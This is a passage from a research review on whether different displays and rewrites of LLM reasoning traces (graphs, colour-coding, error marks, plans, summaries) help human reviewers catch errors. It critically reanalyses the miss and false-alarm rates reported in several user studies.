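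*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) studies six ways of displaying reasoning. Participants choose a step, "No error" or "I cannot determine". The last option should reduce guessing by letting people say when they are lost. The researchers plant the errors themselves and score detection and localisation separately. Planting errors avoids much of the trouble that Yeadon and colleagues' annotators had in agreeing on the first flawed step. However, one planted error can make several later steps false, so reviewers still need to know whether to name the first false step.

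Localisation scores can mislead when the layouts divide the reasoning differently. If one version has 20 steps and a rewritten version groups them into 5, a guesser's chance of picking the right one rises from 5% to 20%. Counting neighbouring steps as correct also raises that chance, to about 15% in the 20-step version. To compare the versions fairly, researchers would have to make reviewers locate the error in the same unit in both, for instance the false sentence.

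A stricter test is to ask reviewers why the step is wrong. Chen and colleagues did this when they tested their tool for inspecting traces, but each participant reviewed only two traces, which is enough to learn how people use a tool but far too few to estimate anyone's miss rate. Even if reviewers locate errors precisely, a study can't measure false alarms unless it also includes sound traces.

### Asking reviewers how hard it was

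A new layout may reduce misses by freeing working memory or in some other way. To find out which, researchers need a measure of load that doesn't depend on the misses. Otherwise their reasoning is circular, a problem de Jong complained of.

The simplest way to measure cognitive load is to ask people about it. In 1992 the psychologist Fred Paas introduced a single question about how much mental effort a person had invested, answered on a nine-point scale from "very, very low" to "very, very high". Many researchers now ask how difficult the task was instead, and the two questions can get opposite answers. For example, a reviewer who gives up on an impossible proof can truthfully report great difficulty and little effort.

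Another common questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland published in 1988. It has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand, effort, performance and frustration. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) explains that participants are meant to weight the scales by importance, but researchers often skip this step and use the unweighted "raw" version. The total score is not well suited to reviewing, because physical demand hardly matters and the performance scale records how well people think they did. A reviewer who wrongly believes they caught every error will therefore report a lower workload.

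Neither instrument separates extraneous from intrinsic load. Klepsch, Schmitz and Seufert (2017), in *Development and Validation of Two Instruments Measuring Intrinsic, Extraneous, and Germane Cognitive Load*, tried to separate them by using different questions for each. For intrinsic load, they ask how complex the task was and how much people had to keep in mind at once. Their questions on extraneous load include whether it was exhausting to find the important information, which is almost exactly what one would want to know about a disorganised trace.

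People's ratings of intrinsic and extraneous load overlap. *A Systematic Meta-analysis of the Reliability and Validity of Subjective Cognitive Load Questionnaires* (Krieglstein, Beege and colleagues, 2022) combined 67 experiments, with 7,413 participants in total, that used four questionnaires of this kind. Answers to questions about the same kind of load were reasonably consistent. But intrinsic and extraneous ratings correlated at between 0.30 and 0.53, depending on the questionnaire, when in theory they describe different things and should hardly correlate. Some of the correlation may be real, since complicated material is hard to present simply, but Krieglstein and colleagues think it more likely that learners cannot fully tell the two apart.

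They also found that people who reported more extraneous load learned less, as the theory predicts, but the correlations were only about −0.11 to −0.26. Even the strongest accounts for only about 7% of the variance in test scores. We can't expect a reviewer's complaints about layout to predict the errors they miss much better than that.

Beginners seem to have the most trouble telling intrinsic load from extraneous load. Zu, Munsell and Rebello (2021), in *Subjective Measure of Cognitive Load Depends on Participants’ Content Knowledge Level*, gave 139 trainee teachers a test on electric circuits and a load questionnaire before and after a course on the subject. Their answers about the two types of load formed a single cluster before the course and two clusters afterwards. Having already seen the questionnaire may also have helped them.

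In another experiment, Zu and colleagues had 40 trainee teachers compare a simple circuit problem with three variants. When the researchers added only redundant text, 74% rated the extraneous load as higher. When they made only the circuit more complex, 56% rated the intrinsic load as the same. When they did both, 56% rated the intrinsic load as higher. Apparently the redundant text made the physics seem harder. A reviewer new to a subject might similarly attribute difficulty to the mathematics when it comes from a badly organised trace.

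Knowing more can make a task seem more complex. *Can prior knowledge increase task complexity?*, a study of 118 people in the Black Forest area, reports cases where those who knew more about forestry found a problem more complex than novices did, because the novices underestimated what it involved. Similarly, a reviewer who doesn't see what there is to check may find a trace easy to review and miss the error for the same reason.

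Felt effort can also affect confidence. The meta-analysis *The Relation Between Perceived Mental Effort, Monitoring Judgments, and Learning Outcomes* (2024) found that learners who feel they are working harder think they have learned less, and that effort is related to what they actually learn only through that judgment. So if reviewers say a new layout feels easier, we should expect them to be more confident, but we can't conclude that they miss fewer errors.

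### Measuring load without asking

Some researchers prefer measures that do not rely on self-report, such as a *secondary task*. While checking a trace, the reviewer also presses a key at each tone or remembers some digits. Slower or less accurate responses suggest that the trace is taking up more working memory. But the secondary task uses working memory too, so it could overload a reviewer who was coping and cause some of the misses that the study is meant to count. This is a reason to use it on separate traces from those used to count misses.

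Pupils widen as mental demands rise, and an eye tracker can record this without interrupting the reviewer. But pupils also widen in dimmer light. A coloured graph and a page of black text differ in brightness, so researchers comparing layouts could easily mistake the effect of a darker screen for a heavier load. Counting how often reviewers' eyes jump between a step and its premises is probably more useful, because it comes close to measuring the search that better organisation should remove.

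Asking people to rate their own load has worked surprisingly well compared with these methods. Ayres, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Validity of Physiological Measures to Identify Differences in Intrinsic Cognitive Load*, reviewed 33 experiments in which people did tasks of varying complexity. They checked whether each measure of load detected at least as many differences between tasks as the performance scores did. Single ratings of effort, difficulty or demand did so in all eight experiments that used them, the overall NASA-TLX score in 7 of 10, and pupil size in 7 of 11. Measures of brain activity did so in only 11 of 34 cases.

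This shows that people can tell when a task is harder, but a study of layouts needs slightly different evidence. Ayres and colleagues chose experiments in which only intrinsic load varied, and they knew of no physiological measure that could distinguish the kinds of load.

Response time is easy to record but hard to interpret. A reviewer may take longer because the trace is confusing or because they are being careful, and may finish quickly because the trace is clear or because they have stopped checking. Every study should still record time, because reviewers can make up for a disorganised trace by working more slowly. An organised trace might then cut review time from ten minutes to six without changing the number of missed errors, and a study that counted only misses would not detect that benefit.

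### What a decisive study would measure

An experiment can avoid much of the trouble with questionnaires by randomly assigning reviewers to see the same reasoning, with the same flawed steps, in one layout or the other. Intrinsic load is then the same on average in both groups, so any difference in total load must come from the layout or from how hard people chose to work. A single rating after each trace may be enough to detect that difference. This only works if the organised version leaves out nothing relevant and gives no hint of where the error is.

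Each reviewer should see a given trace only once, because someone who has already found the error will find it again in any layout. Many of the traces should be sound. For every trace, the researchers would record whether the reviewer called it flawed, which step they named, how long they took and how much effort they reported. It would also help to ask how confident reviewers were, so that researchers could compare hits and false alarms at several confidence thresholds instead of one.

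If cognitive load theory is right, reviewers given the organised version should miss fewer errors, locate more of them, report less effort and take no longer. If they miss fewer errors but spend twice as long, the extra time may be the reason. If misses and false alarms move in opposite directions and d′ stays the same, the layout has only changed how readily reviewers flag an error. If reviewers locate more errors in the same time but report just as much load, the layout is worth using, but it may not work by freeing working memory.

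## Showing the same reasoning differently: colour, graphs and error marks

The simplest way to test cognitive load theory's prediction is with a *layout change*, which shows the same reasoning in a different form, such as a graph. If reviewers then miss fewer errors, the display should be the reason.

### A graph against plain text

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) came close to running this test in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They asked 125 undergraduates at two American universities to check ten solutions each. The solutions were to school maths problems from GSM8K, a widely used collection of word problems, and had four to seven steps. The students had to say whether each solution was right and, if not, which step was wrong. Other researchers had already planted nine kinds of error in the flawed solutions, such as a miscalculation,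 a missing step or a wrong unit conversion.

Each student saw one of four formats. The plain version gave the problem, the explanation and the answer as ordinary text. The other three put the problem in a panel on the left, with a short summary of its key quantities, and gave each quantity its own colour wherever it appeared. On the right, the interactive text showed one step at a time, with buttons to go forward and back. The pseudo-code format showed each step as a line of a simple program, and the graph showed the quantities as boxes joined by arrows.

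| Format | Correct verdicts | Flawed step located | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Students who used any of the three interactive formats did significantly better than those who read plain text at judging solutions and locating the flawed step. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the interactive formats. Time did not differ significantly between any two of the formats, including plain text, so there is no sign that students found more errors by reading more slowly.

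The accuracy result is the weaker of the two because nine of each student's ten solutions were flawed. A student who called all ten wrong without reading them would have scored 90%, higher than any group's average. A format that only made students more suspicious would therefore have looked like an improvement.

Even so, we can work out that students with the graph missed fewer flawed solutions. Plain-text readers caught at most 0.735 / 0.9 = 81.7% of the flawed solutions, and they caught that many only if they got the one sound solution wrong every time. Graph readers caught at least 84%, or (0.856 − 0.1) / 0.9, even if they always got the sound one right. The miss rate was therefore at least 18% with plain text and at most 16% with the graph. We can't tell from these figures whether the graph made errors easier to see or made students more inclined to suspect one.

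Greater suspicion among graph readers cannot explain their 19-percentage-point lead over plain-text readers in locating errors. Plain-text readers judged at most 29% of the flawed solutions sound. If they had called those flawed too and picked a step at random, they would have been right at most a quarter of the time, because every solution had at least four steps. That would have raised their localisation score by about 7 percentage points.

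We learn very little about false alarms, because each student judged only one sound solution. That makes about 31 judgments per format. If a fifth of them were false alarms, the true rate could be anywhere between 6% and 34%. Zhou and colleagues included only one sound solution because they wanted every student to see all nine kinds of error and thought a balanced set of 18 solutions would tire people.

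The statistics also seem to contain a mistake. Zhou and colleagues give the same figure, H(3) = 13.12, for the three overall tests of whether the formats differed in accuracy, in localisation and in time. Three different sets of measurements would almost never produce identical results, so at least two of these figures are probably copying errors. The comparisons between pairs of formats have separate figures and are a safer guide.

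### Why the interactive formats may have helped

Cognitive load theory does not obviously predict this result, because a tidier layout should make no difference if a few steps of arithmetic do not fill an undergraduate's working memory. All the students had taken mathematics beyond high-school level and the problems were for children, yet those who read plain text failed to locate about a third of the errors.

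Zhou and colleagues defend their choice of participants by arguing that checking is a different task from solving, and they compare the students to programmers who review other people's code. Their argument is reasonable, but we still can't tell whether the plain text overloaded the students or they just read it carelessly. Volunteers in a classroom have little reason to check every line, and a display with colours and buttons may have kept them interested.

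The experiment did not measure cognitive load, which might have helped to settle this. Zhou and colleagues treated response time as a sign of effort and asked students afterwards what they thought of the format. The students' opinions were a poor guide to their performance. Students with interactive text and students with plain text both gave their format fairly low ratings for helping them understand solutions and identify faulty steps, but those with interactive text located 79% of the errors, against 66% for those with plain text.

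It is also hard to say which feature helped, because the interactive formats differed from plain text in several ways at once. The pseudo-code format did about as well as the interactive text without hiding the later steps, so showing one step at a time is probably not essential. All three interactive formats had the colours, the side panel and the summary. The summary changes more than the layout, because it lists quantities that a reader of the plain text has to pick out of the problem.

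If working memory were the cause, the interactive formats should help more with a number that contradicts the problem than with a slip like 6 × 7 = 48, which a reader can spot within one line. Zhou and colleagues tested each of the nine kinds of error and found no significant difference between formats for any of them. They interpret this as evidence that the benefits are general. But each student saw each kind of error only once, so each test had only about 31 answers per format, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

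A language model built the pages from text in which a tag identified the flawed step, so it may have presented flawed steps slightly differently from sound ones, even though fixed templates limited how much the pages could vary. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* later used a similar matched design for formats that change the text of the reasoning itself.

### Colour on its own

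Zhou and colleagues took colour-coding from an experiment in which colour had made people miss more errors. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models answer questions about arithmetic and short passages, and mark the facts they used. Matching colours linked each fact in the question to the place in the answer that relied on it. The researchers then removed the colours to make a plain version with the same wording.

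Sixty-three students each judged ten answers, either all coloured or all plain, from a pool in which half the answers were wrong. They had two minutes per answer and could not use scratch paper. Layout ought to matter under these conditions, because people cannot make up for a poor layout by taking notes or reading very slowly.

| | Plain | Coloured |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers passed as right (miss rate) | 27.8% | 45.2% |
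| Right answers rejected (false-alarm rate) | 21.2% | 15.5% |
| Average time per answer | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |

Students with coloured answers were faster and rejected fewer correct answers, but they missed far more wrong ones. A rough calculation from the spread of individual scores suggests that the rise in missed wrong answers is unlikely to be due to chance, but the fall in rejected correct answers could be. Sensitivity (d′) fell from about 1.4 to 1.1, and the criterion rose from about 0.1 to 0.4, so the main change was that students accepted answers more readily.

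The scoring may explain part of this. When a student ran out of time, Nguyen and colleagues recorded the verdict as "incorrect". Plain-text readers were slower and probably ran out of time more often, which would have raised both their hits and their false alarms. But if timeouts were equally common for right and wrong answers and caused the whole difference in false alarms, they would explain only about 3 points of the 17-percentage-point difference in miss rates.

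Nguyen and colleagues estimate that colour would still improve people's overall accuracy, by about 3 percentage points on average across 17 sets of questions, because models are usually right. But accuracy can rise even when people miss more errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong. At the rates in the table, colour would raise accuracy from about 78% to 83% and prevent 54 false alarms, but people would miss 23 of the 50 errors instead of 14.

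One of the answers that fooled students shows how this can happen. The question was how many field goals an American football player had kicked in the fourth quarter. The model coloured two field goals and answered two, but the passage mentioned a third, which the model had left uncoloured. A student who compared only the coloured parts would have found that they all matched. Because the model that made the mistake also chose the colours, they drew attention away from the field goal it had overlooked.

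Colour may be more useful when it points to evidence against an answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. The researchers suggest automatically detecting and highlighting such inconsistencies.

Misses may have fallen in Zhou and colleagues' experiment but risen in the other because Zhou's students had to name the flawed step and nearly all their solutions were flawed, which gave them good reason to keep looking. The summary they were given may also have helped. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) gives some support to the idea that added information matters more than style. Rephrasing a model's explanation did not help raters detect errors, but rewriting it with relevant outside information did. Most of this evidence came from AI raters, with only a small human study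 to support it.

### Viewers for long traces

A seven-step solution leaves little to organise, while a real trace can run to hundreds of sentences. Researchers have built several viewers for long traces, and people generally like them, but studies so far have not shown convincingly that reviewers who use them miss fewer errors.

In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) divided DeepSeek-R1's traces into the four stages that Marjanović and colleagues had described. A second model summarised each stage in a sentence, and readers could click through to the original text. Two viewers showed the stages, one as nested blocks and the other as a timeline. Eighteen people each read three traces, one as raw text and one in each viewer.

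The viewers made the task feel easier. Median workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire fell from 20.5 out of 100 with raw text to 12.5 with the blocks. One participant called the raw trace "a book without chapters". But participants did not judge the model's answers more accurately. They were right 17 times out of 18 with raw text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline, and the time they took did not differ significantly. The problems were so easy that there was almost no room for improvement.

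Felder and colleagues also asked people to find the step where the model became confident of its answer, which is a little like localisation because it means finding one place in a long text. Eleven people succeeded with raw text, 13 with the blocks and only 8 with the timeline. People were much better with the viewers at estimating how much of the trace the model had used to check its work, but the viewers displayed that figure.

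The first version of ReTrace also included a graph with arrows between steps. Felder and colleagues dropped it after a pilot with four experts. One expert liked the arrows, but the others preferred a clear reading order, and the arrows crossed in dense traces. The advantage of graphs in Zhou and colleagues' experiment may therefore not extend to traces with a hundred steps.

*Interactive Reasoning* (2025) tested Hippo, a viewer that turns a trace into a tree whose branches people can edit. Sixteen people used both Hippo and an editable text version to think through everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take over the finances of ageing parents who want to stay independent. On a seven-point scale, they rated Hippo's layout at 6.0 and the text's at 3.4. They also felt more aware of the model's assumptions with Hippo.

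These dilemmas have no correct answer, so there were no errors to count, but participants reported how cautious they were when reading the model's final response. Average caution was slightly higher with Hippo, but the difference was not significant. Seven people became more cautious and seven became less cautious. One of those who became less cautious explained that after working on the reasoning, they trusted the response to reflect their feedback.

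*Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025) lets people correct a model's reasoning on a graph. A user can delete a bad step along with everything that depends on it, add a better one, and have the model continue from there. This raised the accuracy of final answers by up to 24 percentage points compared with methods that involved no user. The gain does not measure how many errors people noticed, because it also depends on what they added and what the model did next. For an ordinary chain of thought, the graph links each step only to the next, so the user still has to search for distant premises.

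### Marking the steps that look wrong

ReasonDiag, a tool built by Chen and colleagues, links steps to distant premises and marks in red the steps it classifies as wrong. The team had first surveyed nine experienced users, who looked for errors in different ways. One started with the model's plan, another with its key assumptions and results, and a third with the places where it repeated itself. One checked facts in a web browser, and another wanted a tool to review each step and flag possible errors.

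ReasonDiag starts by splitting the trace into sentences. GPT-5 labels each one by its role, such as recalling a fact or doing a calculation, and sets aside sentences like "Let us consider this approach", which contain nothing to check. GPT-5 then lists the earlier steps that each remaining step relies on. Chen and colleagues call the resulting network a *premise tree*.

The tool then checks facts and logic separately. A fact-checking program called Loki searches the web for evidence for and against each step. ReasonDiag marks the step if the evidence contradicts it, if the sources conflict, or if Loki finds no evidence. To check logic, GPT-5 translates the step and its premises into formulas. Z3, a program that works out whether a set of formulas can all be true together, then tests whether the step follows from its premises. For example, if a trace says that the Hubble Space Telescope was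 launched in 1992 and calculates its age as 2025 − 1992, the fact check should catch the date, because Hubble was launched in 1990, but the logic check should accept the subtraction.

A reviewer can click on a marked step to see its premises and the evidence against it. One participant, a mathematics student, used this to work backwards through a trace of 97 steps. ReasonDiag had outlined the final answer in red because it depended on an earlier error. The student followed the red lines back to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed one from the thousands without reducing that digit.

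But a wrong link can hide an error. In the school play problem, if the premise tree linked the cost of programmes to the original 300 tickets instead of the corrected 270, Z3 would confirm that 300 × £0.50 is £150, and ReasonDiag would leave the flawed step unmarked.

The logic check can also reject a sound step, because it fails any step that is missing even a small assumption. In the problem about pens, "130 / 12 is about 10.8, so 11 boxes" follows only if the school has to buy whole boxes, and that assumption isn't in the trace. A person would hardly notice the gap, but ReasonDiag might mark the step as an error.

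Chen and colleagues tested ReasonDiag on 13 traces from DeltaBench, a collection of long traces with known errors. Ten annotators, nine of them doctoral students, labelled the 1,171 sentences that contained something to check. Averaged over the 13 traces, ReasonDiag marked 80% of the flawed sentences, but only 31% of its marks were correct. When asked directly to find the errors, GPT-5 caught 66% of them with the better of two prompts, and 43% of its marks were correct. The annotators also counted errors that the reasoning model later corrected, so some correct marks would not matter to a reviewer checking only whether the final argument is sound.

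About 44% of the false marks were on steps that depended on another wrongly marked step. In one trace, the model correctly stated that any sum of consecutive integers is the difference of two triangular numbers (numbers such as 1, 3, 6 and 10). Loki found evidence against a related but different claim, so ReasonDiag marked this step and the steps that relied on it, 18 in a row. Another run in the same trace was 98 steps long. A reviewer who finds the first false mark can dismiss the whole run, but could then miss a real error within it.

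Sixteen people then tried ReasonDiag on two traces each. On average, they rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating flawed steps and 6.0 for judging whether the reasoning was correct, but only 5.4 for how clearly the overview showed errors spreading. One complained that when many lines crossed, it was impossible to tell which steps they connected. Chen and colleagues conclude that the tool helps people find errors better than plain text alone, but they had no control group that used plain text and do not report how many errors the participants missed. The ratings therefore show only that people found the tool helpful.

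### What marks do to a reviewer's attention

Unlike a tidier layout, an error mark shows the reviewer where to look. At ReasonDiag's average precision, about seven marks in ten are wrong. Chen and colleagues accept this because they think a missed error is worse than a false mark. A reviewer can dismiss a false mark after checking one step, but has to search the whole trace to find an unmarked error. This argument works only if reviewers take every mark seriously and keep reading the unmarked steps.

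Suppose a trace has 100 checkable steps and 10 of them are flawed. At ReasonDiag's average rates, it would mark 8 of the flawed steps and 18 sound ones. The other 74 steps would contain 2 errors. If R is the share of errors that the tool marks, m is the share of marked errors that the reviewer confirms, and u is the share of unmarked errors that the reviewer finds, then

miss rate = 1 − (Rm + (1 − R)u).

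The next table uses R = 0.8 and invented values for the reviewer, who catches 70% of errors without any marks.

| How the reviewer works | Errors missed out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Without marks | 3.0 |
| Confirms 90% of marked errors and checks the unmarked steps as carefully as before | 1.4 |
| Confirms 90% of marked errors and skips the unmarked steps | 2.8 |
| Confirms 80% of marked errors and skips the unmarked steps | 3.6 |

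Marks could halve the miss rate, but most of that benefit disappears if the reviewer stops reading the unmarked steps. Skipping them would be tempting, because only about 3% are flawed and it saves three quarters of the reading. If the reviewer also becomes impatient with false marks and dismisses a few real ones, they miss more errors than they would without marks. Skipping the unmarked steps does more harm to a reviewer who was already very good. Someone who catches 80% of errors unaided would catch fewer by skipping those steps, even if they confirmed 90% of the marked errors.

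The unmarked errors are unlikely to be a random selection. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) compared three prompts for a model checking reasoning for errors. The first only posed the question of whether there was an error, the second defined three types of error, and the third also included an instruction to check for a missing necessary premise. The model's success in finding an error depended partly on whether the prompt covered it. An automatic checker may therefore be weakest on errors its designers did not expect, and a reviewer who relies on its marks will miss the same ones. Missing premises are especially hard to mark because there is no sentence to colour red.

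None of these studies of trace viewers measured whether people check unmarked steps less carefully. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) provides some indirect evidence. It compared how people judged a model's answers with and without written criticisms from another model. People working alone found flaws in 54% of the answers, and those who saw the criticisms found flaws in 78%. They took a bit longer, mainly because they had more flaws to write down.

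This is encouraging, but the increase was largest for minor flaws, so the assisted reviewers may not have missed fewer serious errors. They also rated the answers lower, so they may have become more critical in general. To check this, we would need to know how often they criticised something that was fine.

In the same experiment, most of the flaws that assisted reviewers recorded came from the model's criticisms, and these alone were about as numerous as the flaws that unaided reviewers found. The assisted reviewers therefore added fewer flaws of their own than unaided reviewers found. This must be partly because the model had already listed flaws they would have noticed anyway, but they may also have searched less once they had a list.

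## Rewriting the reasoning: plans, self-contained steps and summaries

Some complaints about traces concern the writing more than the display. One user in Chen and colleagues' survey said that steps jumped abruptly and had little connection to earlier statements, which adding colour would not fix. *Rewriting* changes the text, for instance by adding a plan, restating the premises in every step, or replacing the trace with a summary. It could remove more extraneous load than a layout change. But it could also remove or move the flawed step, so it is harder to be sure that readers of the original and rewritten versions are looking for the same error.

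### Plans and subproblems

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong had GPT-5 write solutions in six formats. In plain chain of thought, the model is told to think step by step. In Plan-and-Solve, it first lists the relevant numbers and makes a plan, then carries it out. For the school play, the plan might be to find the number of tickets, then the income, the costs and the profit. In Least-to-Most, the model turns the problem into a series of questions, such as "How many tickets does the school sell?", and carries each answer forward to the next.

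The other formats were a direct answer with little reasoning, a set of separately sampled solutions with a majority vote (self-consistency), and Buffer of Thoughts, where the model fills in a stored template for that type of problem.

Fifty people from classes at Oregon State University took part. Each looked for errors in one problem, shown in all six formats in random order, with errors planted in some of the versions. The traces averaged about four steps, where a step is a marked unit of the solution. In the table's counts, "flagged" includes people who answered "I cannot determine".

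| Format | Flawed traces passed as sound | Flawed step named | Sound traces flagged | Voted most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 2 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 11 |
| Least-to-Most | 2 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 5 of 24 | 11 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 1 of 24 | 12 of 24 | 5 of 26 | 13 |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 1 of 27 | 12 of 27 | 4 of 23 | 7 |
| Self-consistency | 3 of 46 | 30 of 46 | 13 of 104 | 0 |
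| Direct answer | 1 of 26 | 15 of 26 | 3 of 24 | 3 |

Lim and colleagues report localisation scores of 95.5% for plain chain of thought, 90.5% for Least-to-Most and 57.1% for Plan-and-Solve. These are higher than the counts above would give because they divide by the number of people who named a step, leaving out those who saw no error or couldn't tell. As shares of all the flawed traces, the scores are 88%, 73% and 50%.

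The formats hardly differed in how many errors people missed. People judged only 10 of the 173 flawed traces to be sound, so a better format could hardly have reduced misses. Misses may have been rare partly because everyone saw the same problem six times. Someone who had already read a sound solution could spot a planted error by comparing the numbers.

Lim and colleagues emphasise false alarms, which were 7.7% for plain chain of thought, 19.2% for Plan-and-Solve and 20.8% for Least-to-Most. But plain chain of thought (2 of 26) and Least-to-Most (5 of 24) differ by only three people. Their true rates could be anywhere from about 2% to 24% and from 9% to 40%, respectively. If the two formats were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time.

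The mix of problems also differed. A third of the problems used for error detection were factual questions. The researchers planted errors in these only for Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts, so every plain chain-of-thought trace on a factual question was sound. If people raise fewer false alarms on factual questions than on arithmetic, plain chain of thought would look better for that reason alone.

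Plan-and-Solve's poor localisation is harder to dismiss. If the formats were equal, a gap as large as 12 of 24 against 21 of 24 would arise by chance about one time in ninety. But six formats make fifteen possible pairs, so some pair was likely to look different. A plan could plausibly cause the gap because each quantity appears in the plan before the model calculates it, so a reader who senses that the number of programmes is wrong has more than one place to look for the error.

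But the planted errors may have been odd. The researchers also asked people what type of error they had found. None of the 12 people who named the right step in a Plan-and-Solve trace named the right type, compared with 10 of 21 for plain chain of thought and 11 of 19 for Least-to-Most. Only six Plan-and-Solve traces contained errors, so a couple of ambiguous errors could have lowered the score considerably.

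### What people preferred

Plan-and-Solve was the most popular format, but only by 13 votes to 11. People's opinions on narrower questions were sometimes quite accurate. Sixteen said incorrect steps were easiest to detect in plain chain of thought, and 6 chose Plan-and-Solve. But when asked which format made them most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning, 16 chose Plan-and-Solve, 15 chose Least-to-Most and only 4 chose plain chain of thought. Plans seem to have increased people's confidence in their judgments without improving those judgments.

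People also found plain chain of thought the easiest to understand, rating it 4.12 out of 5 on average, against 3.62 for Plan-and-Solve and 3.28 for Least-to-Most. If the versions meant to be more organised were harder to read, cognitive load theory would not predict that reviewers miss fewer errors in them.

Breaking the problem into questions also didn't help people agree on which step introduced an important supporting fact. Their agreement was 0.05 with Least-to-Most and 0.07 with plain chain of thought, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

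### Self-contained steps

Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, explicitly tested cognitive load theory. He argued that unstructured traces overload working memory because readers must track facts, inferences and interim results at once. He therefore prompted a model to write steps that a reader could check individually. Each step states its goal, premises and result, and hidden tags link the premises to their sources. In the school play example, the step about programmes would restate the number of tickets and the price of a programme, and clicking on a premise would highlight its source.

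Eighty people recruited online each checked four solutions to school maths problems, two right and two wrong. One group saw self-contained steps in the interactive display, and the other saw a standard chain of thought. When people judged a solution wrong, they wrote feedback and the model tried again.

| | Self-contained steps | Standard text |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (out of 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
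| Usefulness (out of 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust (out of 7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| People who caught at least one wrong solution | 13 of 37 | 24 of 43 |
| Successful corrections, among those people | 36% | 60% |

The improvements in ease of use and usefulness were statistically significant. The differences in judgment and correction were not, though both favoured the standard text.

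Schröppel does not report miss rates, but we can work out their limits. The 37 people with self-contained steps judged 148 solutions and got 92 (62%) of those judgments right. Only 74 of the solutions were correct, so they must have caught at least 18 of the 74 wrong ones. They caught at most 26, because only 13 people caught any and each saw two wrong solutions. Their miss rate was therefore between 65% and 76%. The same calculation for the standard text gives 44% to 64%.

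So the people with self-contained steps missed more errors, even on the assumptions most favourable to them. This could still be chance, because the difference between 13 of 37 people and 24 of 43 falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. The wrong solutions may also have contained different errors, because the model wrote them separately for each format. But the study found no sign of the benefit that readers believed they were getting.

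### Is length an explanation or an excuse?

The self-contained solutions were about three times as long as the standard ones, at roughly 1,090 tokens against 345. Some of the extra length came from tags, which the reader did not see, but much of it was context that standard text leaves implicit. Schröppel suggests that the extra length may have cancelled out the benefit of the structure.

The redundancy effect could explain this, since restating every premise of a short solution may add more reading than it saves in searching. But Schröppel measured neither load nor the effect of length, so redundancy is only a possible explanation. People also found the longer version easier to use, which counts slightly against redundancy because unnecessary text should make a solution harder to use, though the clickable display may have made up for this.

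Another explanation fits just as well. The model, Llama 3.3-70B, solves about 95% of problems like these, so its errors may often come from misreading the question. Suppose it takes "half as many again" to mean "half as many". A self-contained step would restate the wrong number as a premise and then calculate with it correctly. Each step would look correct, and the reader would find the mistake only by going back to the question, which self-contained steps give them less reason to do.

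These explanations make different predictions. If redundancy causes the missed errors, cutting repeated premises from steps that follow directly from the previous line should lower the miss rate, and padding the standard text to 1,090 tokens should raise it. If self-contained steps encourage people to check each step in isolation, shortening the steps should do little to help them catch misread questions, and they should catch arithmetic slips just as well as before.

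The most direct evidence on length comes from Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*. They asked 24 professionals to judge GPT-5's answers to 15 questions from a critical-thinking test. A typical question was whether an argument depended on a certain assumption. Each answer had a short analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. In seven answers, the researchers left the analysis unchanged but made the conclusion wrong.

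| Length of answer | Chance of catching a wrong answer | 95% interval | Chance of accepting a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 13–42% | 72% |
| Medium | 54% | 36–71% | 81% |
| Long | 31% | 17–49% | 80% |

Friedman and colleagues see a possible "sweet spot" at medium length. But they sorted GPT-5's answers into three groups by word count, rather than writing the same answer at three lengths, so each group had only two or three wrong answers on average. One unusually obvious mistake could create the peak, and the intervals overlap.

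Their longest answer had 150 words, probably fewer than even Schröppel's standard text, so the study doesn't show whether a thousand tokens is too many. To catch the errors, a reader had to notice that the last line contradicted the analysis just above it. Some did, and one remarked that the breakdown seemed fine "but then there is a switch at the end". Yet people missed about half or more of the wrong answers at every length, which suggests that overload is not the only reason people miss errors.

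### How a summary can hide the flawed step

If length is the problem, the obvious solution is to summarise, and people do find summaries easier. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), 25 people rated raw DeepSeek-R1 traces and another 25 rated summaries of under 100 words. The problems asked about events that overlapped in time and came with a list of all the facts needed to answer them.

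Mental demand averaged 4.65 out of 5 for the raw traces and 2.87 for the summaries, while frustration averaged 4.58 for the raw traces and 2.04 for the summaries. (The paper calls these figures medians, but they must be averages, since the median of 25 whole-number ratings is a whole number.) The differences in effort and frustration were statistically significant, but the difference in mental demand narrowly missed significance.

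Bhambri and colleagues asked people how far they agreed that the reasoning had no major gaps or missing steps. The raw traces scored 3.33 and the summaries 4.54, although a summary of a long trace has to leave out most of its steps. Readers of the summaries presumably noticed fewer gaps because they could not see what was missing. The study did not ask anyone to find errors, but this result suggests that doing so would be worthwhile.

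The school play shows how this could hide an error. The model used the old figure of 300 tickets to calculate the cost of programmes, and got £150 instead of £135. Here are three possible summaries:

- "The school sells 270 tickets for £1,080. After £250 for the hall and £150 for programmes, it makes £680." The error is still there, and a reader who divides £150 by 50p will find it.
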